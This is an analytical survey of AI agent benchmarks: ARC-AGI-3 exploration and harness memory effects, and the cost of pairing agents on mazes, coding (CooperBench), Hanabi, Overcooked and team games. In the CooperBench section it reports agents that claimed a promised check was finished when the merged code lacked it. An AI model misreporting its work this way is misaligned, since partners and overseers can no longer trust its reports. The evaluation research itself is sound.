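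Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow and then very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some smaller models still scored near the bottom, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

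Better exploration is only one possible cause of Opus 5's higher score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined its rules in a more unusual way.

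An agent that already knows a game's rules doesn't need to explore, which raises its score on a test of efficiency. It may have recognised the type of game, much as an experienced player of platform games knows to run to the right. This knowledge is useful, but a high score that comes from it isn't evidence of exploration.

Some of the early failures may also be due to difficulty reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The comparison is loose because the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official score, and some spatial puzzles could not be converted to text. ARC Prize has evidence against this explanation. With a harness built by researchers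 at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game that used the ordinary grid format. The model could therefore read the grid once people had supplied a strategy, though the strategy may have specified what to look for.

A further weakness of the public games is that simple tricks work on all 25 of them, as Liew (2026) found in *Explore Before You Solve*. Ten needed one blind step, five needed one step after a probing action, and eight needed a single action repeated up to 200 times. Of the other two, one needed a repeated key and the other needed varied exploration. Liew concludes that only the private games can test intelligent exploration. ARC Prize likewise does not accept public scores as evidence of progress. It makes the first level of each game easy enough to solve by luck, and its checks on later levels include a million steps of random play.

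### What an agent carries from one move to the next

The two September scores for GPT-6 Astra came from the same model on the same semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read. Several other models show a similar gap:

| Model | Standard or official harness | Harness with the provider's context management |
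|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI reported the 38.3% itself. The last two rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small technology news site, though ARC Prize's results page has the same higher figures. Faisal also gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% in the Standard harness, the best of any model. The 97.7% on the results page probably comes from an adapter, like the page's figures for GPT-6.2 and Argon.

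OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in OpenAI's harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two settings. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move, which the official harness discarded after each action. The other, compaction, summarises old material when the context window fills up instead of just dropping the oldest part.

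Memory matters so much because exploration only helps an agent that remembers what it found. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that explores just as well but has to repeat 10 actions because it didn't note their results scores (20/30)², or 44%. The Standard harness therefore tests both exploration and the ability to judge in advance which discoveries will be worth remembering.

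Extra reasoning doesn't make up for the lost memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

People have argued for both harnesses. An agent that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to those of a human player, who remembers why she made her last move. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes it better for comparing them. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, responded to OpenAI's results by rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings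 and the cost.

That line explains the Duke harness's results. The harness helped Opus 4.6 greatly on one game, but the model still scored 0.0% on another because the harness supplied a strategy that didn't transfer. Memory transfers to any game, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of general ability than a score from a handcrafted harness, though it measures the model and its memory system together.

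A score from either harness also doesn't show where an agent falls short. If Astra had completed every level at a constant pace, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also have got the same score by matching the baseline on some games and getting stuck on the rest. To measure exploration, a tester would have to label each action as a new test, a repeat of an old one or a step towards a known goal. ARC Prize already records runs in enough detail to attempt this. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning.

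A result from ARC Prize's 2026 competition makes ARC-AGI-3 a doubtful proxy for general intelligence. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.6%, using an offline system. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness, although the competition has its own private set of games. A program built for the benchmark can evidently explore these games about as well as a leading general model, but nobody would expect it to do most of the other things that model can do.

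### Exploration in a simple choice

Reducing exploration to a choice between two slot machines removes the grid and most of the demands on memory. Suppose machine A pays $1 half the time. Machine B either always pays $1 or never pays, and there is a 40% chance that it always pays. With one play left, A is better because it is worth $0.50 on average and B is worth $0.40.

With ten plays left, the agent should try B first. If B pays, the agent stays with it and makes $10. If not, it goes back to A and makes $4.50 on average from the other nine plays. Trying B first therefore makes $6.70 on average (0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $4.50), compared with $5 for staying with A throughout. The first play of B makes $0.10 less on average than a play of A, but the information it provides is worth more than that.

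Comparing the two versions helps show why an agent does or does not try B. An agent that tries B only when it has ten plays left is choosing it for the information. One that tries B in both versions may be drawn to anything unfamiliar, and one that never tries it may dislike risk or fail to see the value of the information. Like ARC-AGI-3, this test would measure skill at exploring, but it would not require the agent to see shapes or keep notes. It would not show whether the agent explores when no reward is offered.

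### Agents that choose their own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent neither a prize nor a task. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with tools to list, read and write files, and it ran in the folder that held its own program code. At the start of each run, it proposed a task and then tried to carry it out. It could save notes in a file, which were all it remembered from one run to the next.

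The agent solved most of the tasks it set itself, but the tasks were conventional. Over many runs on its own, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs to test for square and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that these are common exercises in the text such models learn from. The model apparently chose the kind of task that people usually give to programs.

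The agent did not explore its surroundings unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same files. An agent that sought learning progress would have moved on. The researchers call their instruction "programmed curiosity", and an agent that reads files because its prompt urges it to is much like the Terminal-Bench agents that were told to investigate everything.

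Poor note-taking caused some of the repetition. Sometimes the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. It chose more varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, action and outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

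The study is qualitative, covers one model with 4 billion parameters and reports no scores, so it is weak evidence of what leading models would do. Nachkov and colleagues call the evaluation of such agents an open challenge. A tester could start by counting distinct tasks, but an agent could raise that count with endless variations on a number checker. The tester could instead check whether the agent learned something from each task that it used in a later one, which would at least help distinguish a line of inquiry from a set of unrelated exercises.

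## Controlled comparisons of agents working alone and together

The agents in the exploration experiments worked alone. To test how working with a partner affects performance, researchers give one agent a whole problem, then divide the information or the work between two agents and compare the results. They need the solo condition because a team's low score could result from poor cooperation or poor skill. Two agents that can't read a maze, for example, will get lost however well they cooperate.

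### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, define the cost of working together as

tax = solo score − paired score.

If a model solves 80% of a set of problems alone and two copies of it solve 50% together, the tax is 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30. When the partners are different models, the calculation uses the stronger model's solo score. A negative tax means the pair did better than a single agent.

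The tax has a floor effect because a pair can't score below zero. A model that succeeds 20% of the time alone can't have a tax above 0.20, so it would seem to cooperate better than a model with a tax of 0.30 even if two copies of it never solved anything together.

Dividing the tax by the solo score corrects this, since the weak model then loses 100% of its solo performance and the strong one 37.5%. But the ratio is unreliable when the solo score is low. If a model succeeds in 10 of 50 solo attempts, its true success rate could easily be 14% or 26%. With a paired score of 10%, the loss would be 29% if the true solo rate is 14%, and 62% if it is 26%.

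Sun and colleagues therefore chose tasks that one agent should find easy. They only partly succeeded, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models they tested, averaged 0.575 working alone.

### A maze with half the map missing

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes of six squares by six. Each partner received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed all of it. The partners could talk in any format for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree before each move. The score gave credit for partial progress:

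score = (a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

Half the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone with the complete map. When a single agent received both partial maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When each model worked with a copy of itself, nearly all did worse than they had alone, and the performance of small models distilled from larger ones dropped especially sharply. GPT-5 was an exception, doing almost as well in pairs as alone even on 10-by-10 mazes. Its few failures on the smaller mazes came from the program that interpreted its answers.

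The most important failure was in grounding, the process by which partners make sure they mean the same thing. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The mismatch was not obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in both systems. OpenAI's o3 avoided such confusion by first defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini's opening message explained only the map's symbols.

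The opening message affected the rest of the conversation. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of establishing the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues used this effect to help weaker models. They had o3 write the first message to a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of that model. This substantially improved the results of both weak models they tried. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't have given away the route. If two weak models began the conversation and o3 was brought in later, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

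Some of the gap may come from the rules. A single agent could review its whole route before submitting it, whereas a pair's move was final as soon as both partners agreed. The agents were also told that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged pairs from exchanging maps before moving. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid. The program that read the answers couldn't process these separate moves correctly and scored the pair too low.

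### Sending probabilities instead of moves

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026), Shi, Hussing and colleagues used the same kind of maze to study very short messages, in which an agent either named its preferred move or gave a probability for each possible move. In a comparison condition where each agent could read its partner's full messages, pairs almost never succeeded, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of complete mazes alone.

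Agents that share only their preferred moves can withhold information their partners need. For example, two agents, Alice and Bob, are deciding whether to turn left. Alice's first clue raises the chance that left is correct from 50% to 70%, and Bob's lowers it to 55%. Alice has a second clue that would lower it to 45%, but she can interpret it only if she knows Bob's. If they exchange probabilities, Alice can work out Bob's clue from his 55%, and they correctly decide against left. If they exchange only preferred moves, Bob says "left", which he would have said whatever his clue was, so Alice never learns that his clue counted against left. In the mathematical version of this example, exchanging only preferred moves leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

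For three of the four language models, asking for probabilities worked no better than asking for a move, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 mazes with known answers to correct the probabilities before passing them on. This at least doubled each model's average success compared with using the uncorrected probabilities.

But the network may have learned mainly about the mazes. Every route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the network did about as well as a crude rule that replaced the model's message with a 50% chance each for down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule, which is modest evidence that well-calibrated confidence helps both the agent that states it and its partner.

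### Thirty-two tasks and four kinds of failure

Sun and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers on 32 tasks in three families. Spatial tasks involved routes and grids, relational tasks covered topics such as family trees, and constraint tasks required solutions that obeyed a set of rules, such as a meeting schedule across time zones. Each model attempted every task 50 times alone and 50 times with a copy of itself.

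On average, pairs scored 28% lower than agents working alone. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and the strongest lost much less. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

To find how much of the tax came from combining partial views and how much from working with a partner, the researchers also gave both views to one agent, as in the maze study. If a model scored 0.80 with the complete problem, 0.75 with two partial views and 0.50 as a pair, combining the views would account for 0.05 of the tax and working with a partner for the other 0.25. In the actual results, a single agent with both views kept 93% to 99% of its score with the complete problem, and working with a partner accounted for 80% to 86% of the tax.

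To study mixed pairs, Sun and colleagues combined GPT-4.1-nano with three stronger models. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352.

| Stronger partner | Two copies of the stronger model | Mixed pair, stronger model starts | Mixed pair, GPT-4.1-nano starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

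The paper describes the individual models' scores both as results for matched pairs and as results for agents working alone. The first seems more likely, because 0.352 would be a very low solo score on tasks chosen to be easy. If so, the table shows that replacing one strong partner with a weak one lowers the score, but not how much the strong model would lose by working with a partner instead of alone.

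Every mixed pair scored closer to its stronger model than to GPT-4.1-nano. Letting the stronger model start made almost no difference with Claude or DeepSeek, but the pair with GPT-5 did better when GPT-4.1-nano started. The advantage that o3 gained from speaking first in the maze may therefore not apply to other tasks or models.

Sun and colleagues grouped the failures into four stages of a conversation:

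- Grounding: an agent states something that neither view supports. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route through a street map. One listed walls with the rows and columns swapped, and the error carried through to the agreed route.
- Querying: neither agent asks for what it is missing. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues without asking for any, and got one of 12 answers right.
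- Integration: the agents never combine their views. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze after agreeing on a single move.
- Re-derivation: nobody checks the answer. Another DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), then proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation before its partner could reply.

About two-thirds of the failed attempts involved more than one stage. The last two stages were especially hard to separate, because a partner has little to check if nobody has combined the views.

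To test whether these failures caused the tax, the researchers added an instruction for each stage. Agents had to give the source of each quantitative claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before finishing. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% of the tax (95% interval, 24% to 52%). Average recovery was highest for constraint tasks, at 53%, and lowest for spatial tasks, at 27%.

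Without the instruction to recompute, the prompt recovered only 10% of the tax, but removing the instruction to combine the views hardly changed the result. Checking the partner's work therefore seems to have mattered most, although the best combination of instructions differed between task families.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate comparison over 31 of the tasks, the same instructions raised the average score only from 0.402 to 0.439, about half the gain of 0.079 in the main analysis. The low starting score suggests that many of the conversations came from weaker models, so the result may not show how much the instructions would help a strong model.

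### Coding agents that have to merge their work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on software with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents must each add a different feature to the same program, working in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

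The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines, and experts checked that each set could work together. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict if nobody coordinates them. This table gives success rates calculated from the published counts:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Tax | Share of solo success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 0.20 | 42% |
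| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 0.21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 0.22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 0.08 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 0.02 | 27% |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct has the smallest tax, but it solved only 41 tasks alone, so its tax couldn't have been above 0.063. Its lower percentage loss is also weak evidence of good cooperation, because it comes from a difference of only 11 tasks. The floor effect can't explain why MiniMax lost more than the two stronger models and the weaker Qwen3-Coder. Coding skill and skill at cooperation did not rise together in this small group of models, all from 2025.

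The drop in success from working in pairs was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have more effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks. For hard tasks, a floor effect is a simpler explanation, since a single agent rarely completes them and the success rate has little room to fall.

### Talking without agreeing

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but their final success rate was about the same without messaging. For GPT-5, it was 27.9% either way. With an ordinary merge, though, messaging raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. The benefit disappeared only after the researchers resolved conflicts automatically, which repaired many of the clashes that messages would have prevented.

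Messages helped agents agree more on where to make changes than on what the changes should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One planned to make the function ignore capitalization by default, which was correct. The other reported the opposite default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

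Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, the main problem was a wrong belief about the partner. An agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for instance by promising to add a check and reporting it as finished when the merged code didn't contain it. The other 26% failed because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions. With only 50 cases, the order of the three causes is uncertain.

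The researchers suggest that training may contribute to agents' wrong beliefs about their partners. Models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But in this benchmark, an agent has to rely on its partner's account of code it can't see. Successful pairs often made this easier by agreeing on exact boundaries or by having one agent spell out complete options for the other to choose from.

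Better prompts helped only a little. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions in response to failures and used the final version for all the reported results, so the scores in the table already include any benefit. But that version focused on preventing merge conflicts and told agents to specify exact line ranges, which may be one reason they talked so much about locations and so little about behaviour. Sun and colleagues' instructions, such as checking the partner's reasoning before finishing, address more of the remaining failures.

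In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected even with perfect coordination if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If features fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

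### Whether the split was necessary

One objection to all these studies is that the problems didn't need a team. If one agent can solve a maze or build two small features, dividing the job creates unnecessary work. A poor team score may then reflect the experimenter's bad decision to use a team more than a weakness in the agents. The objection is hard to avoid because the tax is most informative when the solo score is high, which is also when a team is least necessary.

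In practice, though, it may be impossible to give one agent all the information, in which case the information is already divided before anyone decides whether to use a team. Davidson and colleagues point to programs too large for one agent's context window and to access rules that let different agents see different files. Agents that belong to separate organisations may also have to keep some information private. Shi and colleagues give the example of robots with different sensors, whose observations may be too large to send or may mean little to another robot.

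Those limits did not apply in the maze experiments, where each partner could have sent its half of the map in a single short message. But this also weakens the objection, because a competent pair could have undone the needless split by having one agent share everything it knew and let the other solve the maze. The results for single agents with both partial views suggest the pair would then have lost very little. CooperBench also allowed agents to divide the two features differently, although its prompt told each agent to implement the one it had been given.

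The objection is still right that the tax is a good reason for a developer not to add another agent when one can handle the whole job and is allowed to see all the information. But cooperation can still matter for general intelligence, which includes it on Google DeepMind's account. An agent that does well only when it has all the information will struggle whenever someone else holds part of it.

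The tax is less useful for jobs that are too large for one agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time alone and a pair succeeds 40% of the time. The tax is −0.30, so the pair looks excellent even if poor coordination caused most of its failures. To detect the poor coordination, a tester would need another comparison, such as how well two people do when given the same divided information.

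## Teams of agents in simulated worlds and in use

Most pairs in the maze and coding experiments were two copies of one model working on a short problem. In practice, an agent may have to cooperate for much longer and with unfamiliar partners. Researchers first studied cooperation with unfamiliar partners in game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning.

### Partners who have never met

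In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from their partners. They work together to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a score of up to 25. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI. Programs can reach superhuman scores through self-play (training with copies of themselves), but they may do so by using a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells a partner to play the first card from the left. A partner who didn't know the code would think the hint was about colour.

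An agent's success with a copy of itself is therefore weak evidence that it can work with other agents. Suppose five codes work equally well and each training run settles on one at random. An agent would always understand its copy, but would have only a one-in-five chance of understanding an agent from another run.

To test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends it as a cheap substitute for tests with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with the Other-Play method averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves (self-play) but 17.36 in cross-play. Agents trained with a newer method averaged 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, so ranking the two methods by self-play would favor the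 one that does worse with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play is still an imperfect substitute for people, since even the newer agents averaged just 13.10 in teams with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

The video game *Overcooked*, in which cooks share a cramped kitchen, gave similar results. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together. When paired with a program that mimicked a human player, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that got stuck when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down an onion, although they had all the skills they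 needed to make more soup.

Agents can also fail because the kitchen is unfamiliar. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones. If the partner and the kitchen are both new, you can't tell from a low score which one caused it. Melting Pot, a set of about 85 scenarios from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem. The agents already know the game world, and only some of the other players are new, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). But the scenarios also call for stubbornness and deception, so a Melting Pot score measures more than cooperation.

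Language models have an advantage over these programs because they already share human languages and don't need to invent a code. A team of copies is therefore a fairer test for them than for a Hanabi program trained by self-play. But copies of a language model also share habits, such as how much detail they put in a message, so their success may not carry over to other partners.

### A survival world with two scores

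In the game ALEM, three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters across nine levels. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues designed it to measure coordination separately from other progress (*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, 2026). Some targets require two or three agents to act in the same step. Others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a time limit.

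A single number, α, sets the difficulty of coordination. Each agent specialises as a forager, miner or warrior, and an agent that attempts another's speciality succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on the Easy setting (α = 0.3) and 10% on Hard (α = 0.9). The Hard setting also cuts the longest time limit for a handover from 17 steps to 6 and requires all three agents more often. The map and the number of chances to coordinate stay the same.

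The game has 93 achievements, and the team earns the reward for each one once, whichever agent unlocks it. Twenty-seven achievements, such as mining coal together, count towards the coordination score. The rest, such as making a pickaxe, count towards the base score. The maximum rewards are 159 and 217, so

coordination score = coordination reward / 159,

base score = base reward / 217,

total score = (coordination reward + base reward) / 376.

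Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team with two copies of itself. On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved almost exactly the 17.6%, 13.8% and 15.4% that a team scores if it earns 28 for coordination and 30 for the rest. The table gives some of the results on Hard.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
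| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The models' average total was about 6% on every setting, but 100% would mean unlocking everything in a very long game. The three human players, who co-wrote the paper, reached 22.1% on Hard after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps. The models' average was a little over a quarter of that. The human score is a rough baseline because it comes from one session by people who knew the game well, and they would probably have scored higher with more time.

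Gemini, with no practice on the game, matched the coordination score of agents that had trained on it for a billion steps. But it had written rules and a note on what each visible coordination target required. Gemma-4-31B's coordination score was 8.8% with the notes and coordination rules, but 0.7% with only the rules of the underlying game. ALEM therefore mainly tests whether agents can carry out a joint action that the prompt has pointed out, and is a weaker test of whether they would notice the need for one.

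### Whether coordination is a separate ability

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score on Hard but only tied for tenth on coordination. It also traded more than any other model, 48.9 times per evaluation compared with Gemini's 29.3. Trading in ALEM works at any distance, and a request stays open for ten turns, so agents don't have to time trades as closely as joint actions.

The average scores don't support Tessera and colleagues' conclusion that coordination is a bottleneck distinct from individual competence. The models scored slightly higher on coordination than on base tasks, and the two averages are percentages of different maximums, so they aren't comparable. Across the 13 models, the published base and coordination scores on Hard have a correlation of 0.71, or 0.94 without GPT-5.4. This suggests that the two abilities mostly rise together, with GPT-5.4 as an exception. Its weakness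 in coordination was unlikely to be bad luck, because its coordination score was far below its base score on all three settings.

The two scores also overlap by design. A team needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, for example, so a team that can't make one also misses the reward for mining diamonds together.

Removing communication gives better evidence that the coordination and base scores measure different things. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma-4-31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its base score rose slightly. In CooperBench, by contrast, messages made almost no difference to the final success rate. One reason for the difference may be that ALEM's agents used messages to agree on a target and when to act. Gemini discussed timing in 35.7% of its messages and Gemma in 21.7%.

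Reducing Gemini's reasoning to the minimum lowered the base score to 10.3% and the coordination score to 9.7%. Reasoning seems to help performance in general, whereas messages mostly help with coordination.

Tessera and colleagues also formed six teams that each combined different models. Every mixed team had a lower coordination score than the average its members achieved when teamed with copies of themselves. The mean gap was 3.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that conventions and plans may be harder to align across different models.

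Some of this loss would occur even if the partners understood each other perfectly. Suppose a task requires three agents to reach a target on time, and three models do so with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Teams of three copies of the same model would succeed 72.9%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time, an average of 32.6%. A team with one of each model would succeed 22.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5), because the reliable agent can't make up for it if either of the others is late.

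Coordination may consist of several abilities. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored four kinds of household teamwork separately: dividing up chores, doing steps in the right order, sharing a tool and passing objects on. Across GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the correlations between the four scores were low, ranging from −0.10 to 0.16. This is only weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because Sol was nearly perfect on three of the four and its scores had little room to vary.

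Comparing models is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 94.7% of the ordering tasks and 38.1% of those that required dividing up chores, while the small model Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 4.9% and 95.0%. However, one model planned for the whole team in these tests, so they measure how well a model can organise several bodies, which is easier than getting independent agents to agree. On a smaller set of tasks with four models, central planning had a success rate of 48.0%, compared with 39.6% for separate agents that could talk and 36.7% for those that couldn't.

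In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of agents from one to five while keeping the total number of steps fixed, and performance generally rose at first and then fell. A model's rank on a test of teamwork may therefore depend on team size.

### Tracing which actions mattered

The benchmark *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has larger teams, with 100 human-written tasks for 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, some agents mine ore, another smelts it and others forge weapons. Agents can't see what their partners see or think, so they have to coordinate by chat. Each agent takes one action per round, and tasks allow 25 to 55 rounds.

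In the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks, at 52.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0%. None of these was a leading model by September 2026. Sending more messages did not mean more success, since GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 per task and Gemini sent 11.0.

A single Gemini agent with everyone's roles and items completed 28.6% of the tasks, so the team did better and the collaboration tax was negative. But ten agents take ten actions per round, so some of the gain probably came from the extra actions. A team that couldn't chat completed only 22.9%. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, which suggests that the researchers ran these comparisons on a subset. On a 35-task subset used elsewhere in the study, the ordinary team completed 54.3%, so the gap would be much the same.

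Because a team can succeed on one member's work alone, Shu and colleagues also introduced a measure called causal collaboration effectiveness:

effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions.

Suppose a miller and a baker have to produce a loaf of bread, and they take these eight actions:

| Round | Miller | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Harvests wheat** | **Collects firewood** |
| 2 | **Grinds the wheat** | Asks whether the flour is ready |
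| 3 | **Gives the flour to the baker** | Collects more firewood |
| 4 | Harvests more wheat | **Bakes the loaf** |

A language model, GPT-4.1, acts as the judge. It first marks the action that completed the task, baking the loaf. It then works backwards one round at a time and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. In round 3, giving the baker the flour made baking possible. In round 2, grinding the wheat produced that flour. In round 1, the harvest provided the wheat and the firewood heated the oven.

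In the resulting graph, arrows run from harvesting to grinding to handing over to baking, and another runs from the firewood to baking. The graph contains five of the eight actions (in bold), so the effectiveness is 0.625. Shu and colleagues also calculate effectiveness for each agent, which is 3/4 for the miller and 2/4 for the baker.

Gemini's average was 0.320, the highest of the four models. Because the average counts every failed task as zero, it doesn't support Shu and colleagues' interpretation that less than a third of all actions contributed to the outcome. If the baker had burned the loaf, the team's score would have dropped from 0.625 to 0, even though the miller had done the same work. On the tasks that Gemini's team completed, 60.9% of actions contributed. Multiplying this by the 52.0% success rate gives 0.317, close to the published average.

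The models' ranking by effectiveness therefore mostly reflects how often their teams succeeded. On completed tasks alone, Claude Haiku led with 0.653, followed by DeepSeek with about 0.625 (calculated from the published averages), Gemini with 0.609 and GPT-5 Mini with 0.571. DeepSeek's team failed far more often than Gemini's but wasted no more of its actions when it succeeded.

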